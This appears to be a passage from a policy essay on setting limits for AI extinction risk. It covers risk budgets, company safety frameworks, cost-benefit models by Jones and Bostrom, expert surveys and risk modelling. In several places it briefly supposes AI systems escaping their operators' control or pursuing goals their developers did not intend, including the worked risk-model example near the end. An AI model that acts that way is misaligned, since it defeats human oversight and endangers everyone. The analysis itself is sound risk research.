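A limit also needs a period. If the probability of extinction is p in each of n years, and the years are independent, the probability that extinction happens at some point is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The term in brackets is the chance of surviving one year, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of surviving n years. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 63 per cent chance of going extinct. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of extinction within a century is about 1 per cent.

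The formula works for model releases as well as years. If developers release 180 models, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the total risk is about 1.8 per cent. This again assumes independence, which is doubtful because developers use similar training methods and their models may share the same flaw. At the extreme, if all 180 models would fail together or not at all, the total risk is only 1 in 10,000. The sum of the separate risks is the highest the total can be, however the models' failures are related, so a cautious regulator can use that figure. But it leaves out disasters that arise only when several systems interact, because estimates for single models don't include them.

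The limit for each model therefore has to come from a limit on the total risk. Suppose a legislature limits the total extinction risk from AI to 1 in 10,000 a year and expects 180 releases. Equal shares would allow each release a risk of about 1 in 1.8 million. That is still too high, because the total also has to cover systems that companies train and use internally, and models already in circulation. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so a downloaded model continues to count toward the total every year.

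Dividing the budget is harder than calculating it. Equal shares for every developer would reward a company for splitting in two. Allocating it first come, first served would encourage developers to race, which adds risk. An auction would give them a reason to make their systems safer, because a safer system would need a smaller share, but the richest companies could buy most of the budget. The NRC's advisers supported limiting any single issue or accident to about 10 per cent of any numerical objective, which might help by stopping one hazard from using up the whole budget. But nobody is responsible for the combined risk from competing AI companies in the way that a nuclear plant's operator is responsible for all the plant's hazards.

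States face the same problem in dividing a limit among themselves. If ten states each adopt a national limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, together they allow a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year for the world. Dividing a global limit by population would give India a larger share than the United States, while dividing it by existing computing capacity would do the reverse. Countries with no AI industry would bear as much of the risk as anyone and might reasonably ask to be paid for shares they do not use.

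### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Such a budget requires a risk figure for each developer, and companies have mostly avoided producing one. Those that have said which systems are too dangerous to release have used capability thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, compare these with risk thresholds. A risk threshold might be the maximum number of percentage points by which a model may raise the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. A capability threshold for the same danger might be the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because they state directly how much risk is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability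 thresholds, and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

Suppose a developer's share of the extinction risk budget for engineered pandemics is 1 in a million a year. Analysts estimate that unrestricted access to a model that can guide a novice through making a certain pathogen would create a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year. The developer may release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk at least a hundredfold. Testers can check whether the model has this ability and, less easily, how often people get past the safeguards. But if the correct estimate was 1 in 1,000, the developer could pass every test and still create ten times its share of the risk.

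The NRC had trouble with a substitute of this kind, a guideline on large releases of radioactive material that was supposed to stand in for the health goals. Its staff tried for years to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that a limit of 1 in a million would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the goals under any definition, and the commission let them stop trying. They could work this out because engineers know how to calculate how many deaths a given release would cause. Nobody can yet make the equivalent calculation for an AI capability, so a threshold could be much too strict or much too lax for years before anyone noticed.

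Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, focus more on who sets the threshold. They compare AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds and decide for themselves how to respond when a model crosses one. Behrens and Özcan make the American reactor figures sound more binding than the NRC does, but the contrast holds, since in all four industries the agency rather than the company makes the final decision on what is safe enough. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

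### What became of the Seoul promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define and disclose the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union said they also intended to define such thresholds.

Twelve companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The companies did worse at defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. Meta scored highest with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost all the others scored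 below 10.

Most of the frameworks describe a harm without giving a probability. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say what chance of such a harm would be acceptable. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but does not state a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind set thresholds for AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, but called the thresholds exploratory and declined to attach acceptance criteria to them. No company documented a process for setting its tolerance, and almost none sought public input.

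In the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic could also loosen their standards by taking competitors' practices into account when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released something equally dangerous without safeguards, its own addition to the risk would be small. That may be true of each company separately, but if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can rise, which is what a budget is supposed to prevent.

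The scores call for some caution because they measure written commitments against a demanding ideal, and a company may do more than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. But readers don't need to trust the scoring to check whether a framework leaves out a probability. The rules in the European Union and California that refer to these frameworks build on what the companies write.

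Official guidance is no more exact. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to set risk-tolerance thresholds. It quotes advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to halt development where "catastrophic risks are present" until developers can manage them. The advice does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as present, and if any probability is enough, the limit is zero.

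### The case for a limit of zero

Some people think zero is the only defensible limit on extinction risk. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues for this limit on the grounds that risks accumulate. Anyone who accepts a risk of extinction for one benefit can be persuaded to accept another risk for the next benefit, and if this happens often enough, extinction becomes nearly certain. Promising to stop later does not help, because the same reasoning will justify another delay then, so people have to refuse now. The essay compares the situation to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred is about 1 in 80 million.

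HSE's general principles lend the conclusion some support. HSE holds that society regards certain risks as unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because the consequences are too extreme, and extinction seems as strong a candidate as any for this category.

The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because repeated risks approach certainty if each one stays above some fixed level, but not if they shrink fast enough. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total never exceeds 2 per cent, however long humanity lasts. The argument therefore rules out a constant yearly limit that continues forever, but not a fixed budget for all time that each project draws on. The author could fairly answer that a society willing to spend the budget once will be willing to enlarge it, and the mathematics does not prevent this.

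A second reply is that no policy has zero risk. If governments stopped all AI development, a war or an engineered pathogen might still kill everyone, and AI might have helped to prevent it. The essay makes exceptions for AI that convincingly lowers the overall risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. One reader replied that building advanced AI differs from playing another round of the game, because success might bring lasting safety and end the game. But the same reader thought the risk of literal extinction from other causes was vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, and concluded that the world should coordinate to pause AI for decades while researchers work on making it safe.

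These replies still allow a more modest rule, that no policy may make extinction more likely than the best available alternative would. What the rule permits depends on how large the other risks are. Suppose that building an advanced AI carries a single 1 per cent chance of extinction and, if it goes well, removes every other extinction risk. If those other risks come to 1 in 10,000 a year, it takes about a century for the risk avoided to equal the risk taken, and if they come to 1 in a million a year, it takes about 10,000 years. If further research could cut the 1 per cent to half a per cent, waiting for it would lower the total risk as long as the delay was less than about 50 years in the first case or about 5,000 years in the second.

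## Weighing extinction risk against the benefits of AI

A fixed limit on extinction risk takes no account of what people would get in return for bearing it. Cost–benefit analysis does. It accepts a risk when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so the highest acceptable risk depends on how much good AI would do. Let δ be a one-off probability that AI kills everyone, and give extinction a value of zero. Building the AI is then worthwhile if

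(1 − δ) × value with AI > value without AI.

Suppose AI would make the future 25 per cent more valuable. An extinction risk δ of 20 per cent would exactly cancel this benefit, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and any smaller risk would be worth taking. The highest acceptable risk rises with the benefits, and much of the disagreement is about how to value them.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), a Stanford economist, worked out in *The A.I. Dilemma* what this condition implies under standard economic assumptions. He first imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction (a figure made up for illustration) for each year of use. A typical American valuation puts a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk is therefore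 as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling. With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but running a 1 in 3 risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start,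 for either value of γ. Doubling the estimated risk can therefore change the recommendation from 40 years of use to none, and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of two.

Jones then considers a one-off risk, as in the condition above, and calculates the highest δ at which people should go ahead. He does this for an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent and for one that makes consumption infinite at once, which he calls a singularity. For each, he also considers the case where AI halves the death rate.

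| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The ceiling on welfare explains why the cutoffs fall so steeply between the first row and the second. With γ at 2, and life valued as above, an average American already has a welfare of 6 out of a maximum of 7. Infinite wealth could add only a sixth to that, which would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent. Americans can also expect to get richer without AI, at about 2 per cent a year, which halves the cutoff to 7.1 per cent. With γ at 1 or below, welfare has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and economists usually assume a γ above 1.

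Even Jones's cautious cutoffs are far above the limits regulators use. The lowest, 1.9 per cent, is 190 times the 1 in 10,000 a year that British regulators tolerate for members of the public, although his figure is for a single gamble, not an annual risk. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity, because each person faces the same risk either way. He accepts that many people would consider extinction worse, and that this could lower the cutoffs.

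### Why longer lives change the result

The last two columns are much higher because the ceiling limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Because he discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, the doubled lifespan is worth only a third more. That gain alone would justify a risk of 25 per cent. Someone who might die of cancer anyway can rationally accept some risk of dying from AI in exchange for a cure, even if he cares little about a larger income.

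The case for accepting a large extinction risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and it assumes that people can't get the same advances more safely. AI systems built for narrow tasks already help scientists predict protein shapes and search for drugs. If such systems could halve the death rate without endangering everyone, growth would be the only remaining reason to accept the more dangerous AI, and the cutoff would fall back below 8 per cent for a γ of 2 or 3.

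### How much to spend on prevention

The same approach can show how much to spend on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically assign to a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Because this sum covers the rest of a person's life, society could spread it over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, spending 5 to 10 per cent of GDP a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

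These sums assume that money could remove the whole risk. Nobody knows how well such spending works, so Jones guesses. In his baseline, the risk is 1 per cent and arrives in ten years, half of it is unavoidable at any price, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Each further dollar achieves less than the one before. The best policy in his model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. He also ran ten million simulations that varied the risk, the value placed on a life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. These results count only people now alive. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the best amount in the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent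 of GDP.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own valuation. He values the life that an average American will have left in ten years at about 120 times a year's consumption, so removing the avoidable half of the risk would be worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would total 158 per cent of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of the avoidable risk. The model seems to include the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years of cost are included, the first dollar buys roughly 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend under his baseline assumptions is zero.

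There is still a case for spending if the first projects work better than Jones assumes. By his valuation, 1 per cent of GDP a year for a decade would be worth spending if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.92 per cent.

### Prevention for the sake of people now alive

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion for a cheaper programme, using rules American agencies already use. Agencies estimate what people will pay to avoid small risks, for instance from the extra wages that dangerous jobs command, and convert the estimate into a value for one life saved. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume the package would lower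 the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount the benefit over ten years at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in official guidance, and still get $646 billion. About $517 billion would go to Americans alive today. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, the package returns more than $20 for every dollar spent.

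The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the least certain number. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Most of the money would go to fighting disease and at most $10 billion to AI, but the smaller sum makes the AI spending easier to justify. At their lowest valuation, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, and the world spends so little on AI safety that the best projects probably remain unfunded. The calculation doesn't settle whether anyone should build dangerous AI, since cheap precautions are worthwhile either way.

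Many advocates of spending to reduce extinction risk are longtermists, who are especially concerned with how well humanity's distant future goes. Some think losing all future generations would be so bad that almost any sacrifice could be justified to make it slightly less likely. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could adopt this view as policy. A government that tried would have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and hold back useful technologies that carried even a very small risk, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to promise not to push governments beyond what cost–benefit analysis supports, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens' preferences and partly because people who fear being sacrificed for the future will not cooperate.

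They also think this restraint does future generations little harm, because precautions overlap. If two measures would each halve the risk of an engineered pandemic, the first removes half of the original risk and the second only a quarter. Citizens can still choose to do more for posterity. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilization, the government should spend the resulting $1.65 billion a year on those shelters.

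This reassurance is most convincing for measures that cost only money. If the most effective precaution against AI were a delay of several decades, people now alive might reject it because they would lose the benefits of AI, while their descendants would gain a great deal from the delay. Their interests would conflict over the delay even if they overlapped on cheaper measures.

### The cost of delay

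In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people die while they wait for a safer AI.

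A simple case shows the trade-off. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. Suppose that AI would end all such deaths as soon as developers launched it. If they launch now with an extinction risk of p, a share 1 − p of people survive. If they wait a year and the risk falls to q, the share is (1 − 0.0076) × (1 − q). Waiting saves more of the people now alive when

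p − q > 0.0076 × (1 − q).

When the risks are small, delaying AI by a year is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by more than roughly 0.76 percentage points. A year's delay for research would be worthwhile if the research lowered the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, but not if it lowered the risk from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

This threshold favors launching sooner because it assumes that AI would end death on the day of its launch, which few people expect. If AI would prevent only half of these deaths, the threshold falls to 0.38 points. Counting years of life instead of lives can lower it further, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases without making them young again, and they gained ten years each, a year's delay would shorten the average person's life by 0.076 years. Extinction would shorten it by about 40 years, so the threshold would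 be less than 0.2 points. But if AI could make old people young again, an 80-year-old who died this year would lose as much as a child would, and the threshold would return to 0.76 points.

Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The average person now has about 40 years left. If the only choice is between launching at once and never launching, then launching raises life expectancy as long as the extinction risk, δ, is below 97 per cent, because (1 − δ) × 1,400 is then greater than 40. This cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33 per cent if AI added only 20 years to the average life. The calculation also gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the next one, although, as Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss between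 doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

When he allows for waiting, his recommendations become more moderate. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when extinction risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent, because a person who faces that chance of death every year can expect to live for 40 more. But deaths cluster in old age, and the share of people who die in the coming year is less than a third of that. The table compares the best delay at his rate and at the actual one, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

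| Extinction risk if launched now | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at a 0.76% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 10% | none | 5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

In the first column of delays, the launch happens once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, and in the second, to about 6 per cent. The longer delays in the second column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, much of the apparent urgency in the basic model comes from treating death as equally likely at every age.

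Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they deploy it, because they could then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. This plan requires that developers can contain the system while they study it, and that competition from rivals leaves them enough time. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at only a few months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive work into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is more abrupt when it resumes.

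Jones's condition compares having AI now with having no AI, but he accepts that waiting may be better when it makes AI safer. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. An August 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Future generations

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people who already exist. In a preface to the forum version, Bostrom says that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. The interests of future generations may be the largest of these. People not yet born lose little if AI arrives a year later, but they lose everything if humanity dies out. If they count as much as the living, the main drawback of delay is the other extinction risks, as in the argument over a limit of zero. If those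 risks total 1 in 10,000 a year, a year's delay is justified when it lowers extinction risk from AI by more than about 0.01 percentage points, which is 1/76 of the threshold when only present lives count.

Even so, concern for the future does not always favour caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of advanced AI with the dangers humanity faces without it. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

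Jones found, surprisingly, that giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the cutoff. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the cutoff from 7.1 per cent to 3.1. But if AI also halves the death rate, it raises the cutoff from 30 per cent to 91, because so many future people would benefit from longer lives. This second result assumes that the death rate would never fall without this AI, which becomes very implausible over such long periods. If medicine would achieve the same thing a century later, the gamble would only bring the improvement forward by a hundred years, and someone who cares about the next million years should not accept a 91 per cent chance of extinction for that.

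Discounting can make outcomes in the distant future count for almost nothing. At 7 per cent a year, a benefit in ten years' time is worth about half as much as one today, and a benefit in a hundred years is worth less than an 800th. People discount partly because money can be invested in the meantime and partly because they prefer to have good things sooner. Neither is a good reason to care less about someone's death because she was born later. Discounting also reduces the value of AI's benefits. Bostrom finds that it lengthens the best delay to AI if AI only extends life, since the extra centuries are far away, but can shorten it if AI makes life much better from the start.

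### Who consents, and who gains?

Cost–benefit analysis approves a project when the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the winners pay no compensation. The values it puts on life come from people who face small risks and often have some choice about them. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, agencies value a life at $10 million. Jones scales this up to $100,000 for a 1 per cent risk, which many people could not afford. But we could instead ask how much people would demand to let someone else impose that risk on them. That sum may be much higher, with no upper limit as death becomes certain. If people have a right not to be endangered, this is the better question, and the acceptable risk is lower than Jones's method suggests.

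People also differ in how much risk they should accept, which averages hide. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption to an average American, but only two and a half times to someone who consumes half as much. If AI offers 10 per cent growth at a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the poorer person should accept and the average one should refuse. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should also want superintelligence sooner, and that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should move faster for their sake. Both arguments assume that the benefits reach these people. Everyone's consumption grows at the same rate in Jones's model, but if most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, the poor would bear the same risk for a much smaller benefit.

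The people who decide how fast to build AI are not a representative sample either. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival would take larger risks than would be good for humanity, and Bostrom mentions profit and glory as reasons to hurry. Jones also considers the market outcome almost certainly inefficient, and raises the idea of taxing the chips used for AI to fund safety research.

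### Keeping the choice open

Passing the cost–benefit test is not enough to justify launching an advanced AI immediately, because a society that waits can still launch it later, while extinction is irreversible. Suppose that an AI is equally likely to carry no risk of extinction or an 8 per cent risk. The average, 4 per cent, is below Jones's cutoff of 4.9 per cent for fast growth, so launching passes the test and raises the expected value of the future by about 0.9 per cent. But if researchers could first find out which kind of AI they had, and developers launched only the safe kind, the expected gain would be about 2.6 per cent. Waiting for the answer is better unless the delay would reduce expected value by more than the difference between the two gains.

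Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds imperfect safety tests to his model. The best plan then changes from a fixed launch date to a rule to launch early if the system keeps passing the tests and to keep working on it if it fails. He notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

However, waiting does not always keep the choice open. Bostrom worries that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban, because whoever is in charge on the new launch date may find reasons to postpone it again. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of this, since it would leave no country where development could continue. A weaker ban leaves the decision to whichever states refuse to join.

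## Whether the probability can be estimated

To enforce a limit on extinction risk, or to weigh the risk against AI's benefits, a government needs to know roughly how large the risk is. Some probabilities are much better founded than others. Car insurers use measured frequencies from records of past crashes. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid wiping out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. The result is a model-based probability, which is only as good as the model and its data. A personal judgement is a number someone reaches by thinking about the evidence, without a calculation that others can repeat.

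All published estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction rest on judgement, because nobody has a measured frequency and the existing models take personal judgements as inputs. Estimates by prominent individuals cover almost the whole scale. Grey and Segerie list the computer scientists Yann LeCun at below 0.01 per cent and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent, though definitions vary between extinction, existential catastrophe and permanent disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who pioneered the methods behind current AI, told the BBC in 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

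### What groups of experts have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022 and published the results in 2023. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) made estimates and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them giving 0.25 per cent or less and another quarter 12 per cent or more. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), from which these figures are taken, describes the tournament as the best exercise of its kind but still advises governments to ignore the numbers.

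AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish in leading AI venues. In 2023 it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a period. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that its 1,580 respondents gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3, with a response rate of about 10 per cent. The doubling of the median overstates the change. The mean rose by only two points, and across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or more, so slightly fewer high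 answers would have brought the median below 10.

FRI's newest survey, from late spring 2026, asked about a less extreme outcome than extinction: AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity. *Bloomberg*, a Greek article on Insider.gr that summarises a Bloomberg report, gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimates for the same years were 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 per cent. Extinction caused by AI would also meet that threshold, so consistent forecasters can't give it a higher probability.

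*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much larger numbers. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI, each rating only the risks within their expertise. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments add no new precautions. But a "catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. A wave of cyberattacks could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone. We also cannot add the 18 figures together, because the risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability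 of at least one catastrophe.

| Survey | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | Mean 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, the highest of the 24 risks |
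| FRI, 2026 | Deaths of at least 10% of humanity | By 2100 | Median 5% (experts), 2.4% (superforecasters) |

Only the tournament's figures are for extinction alone. Quoting the others as chances of extinction overstates what the respondents said, and the gap can be very large. For the period to about 2030, the Delphi experts' figure of 21.5 per cent is about 70 times the 0.3 per cent that FRI's median expert gave for the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

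Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the same chance to machines being able to do every occupation until 2098. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a report from its expert panel because it had presented predictions of what the panellists would later say as predictions of the events themselves.

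Estimates also depend on who answers. When organizers asked the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard nearly the same question as AI Impacts, the mean was 50.5 per cent, presumably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. Surveys that require a number may also exclude people who think no number is justified. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80 per cent, others considered the risk low, and a third group said too little was known to give an estimate.

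### Why discussion did not produce agreement

The tournament paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to its report. A follow-up study traced many disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters mostly kept the opinions they arrived with because there was little evidence that could change them.

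People who reason well can still disagree widely because they start from different estimates. Suppose one forecaster starts at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, and both then learn something that is three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Each should triple their odds, which moves the first to 0.3 per cent and the second to 25 per cent. To bring the first forecaster up to the second's original 10 per cent, the evidence would have to be 111 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Astronomers can get evidence that strong about an asteroid within weeks by tracking its orbit, but a debate about hypothetical machines can't provide it.

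Agreement in a future tournament would not necessarily be strong evidence that the estimates are accurate. Nobody can pay forecasters for being right about extinction, so the organizers of the earlier tournament rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts. Future participants can easily use the published medians to predict what others will say, and estimates could converge on those medians without anyone learning anything about AI.

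### How a risk model works

Risk modellers try to replace a single overall judgement with several smaller ones that are easier to check. The method goes back to a 1975 study for the NRC that broke severe nuclear reactor accidents down into sequences of smaller failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reviews attempts to adapt the method to AI.

An analyst begins with a scenario, for example an AI system that escapes its operators' control and causes a worldwide catastrophe. She divides it into a chain of events and estimates the probability of each event on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole chain. With invented figures of 50 per cent for building a sufficiently capable system, 20 per cent for losing control of it, 20 per cent for failing to stop it in time and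 10 per cent for leaving no survivors, the result is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

This is correct only if the last three figures are conditional. Suppose the analyst instead estimated each step separately and overlooked a 1 in 4 chance that developers and governments are badly prepared. Poor preparation would make them more likely to lose control, more likely to respond too late and less likely to have protected any survivors.

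| Step | Average | Badly prepared (1 in 4) | Well prepared (3 in 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a capable enough system | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Operators lose control of it | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Nobody survives | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Product | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.025% |

The true risk is a quarter of 3.1 per cent plus three quarters of 0.025 per cent, or 0.8 per cent. That is four times the product of the averages, although every average is correct. Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. If a visible loss of control alarmed governments enough to cut the chance of failing to stop the system from 20 per cent to 5, the original product would fall to 0.05 per cent. Analysts can represent such dependence with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which events influence which others, and can update the probabilities as evidence arrives.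 Jackson and colleagues compare a proposal based on these networks with one that estimates risk scenario by scenario, and leave open how best to structure a model.

The analyst also has to state how uncertain each figure is. If the probabilities of the four steps could plausibly be as low as 20, 5, 5 and 1 per cent or as high as 80, 50, 50 and 40 per cent, their product could be anywhere between 0.0005 and 8 per cent. The four figures are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so modellers usually draw thousands of random combinations and report how often each result occurs.

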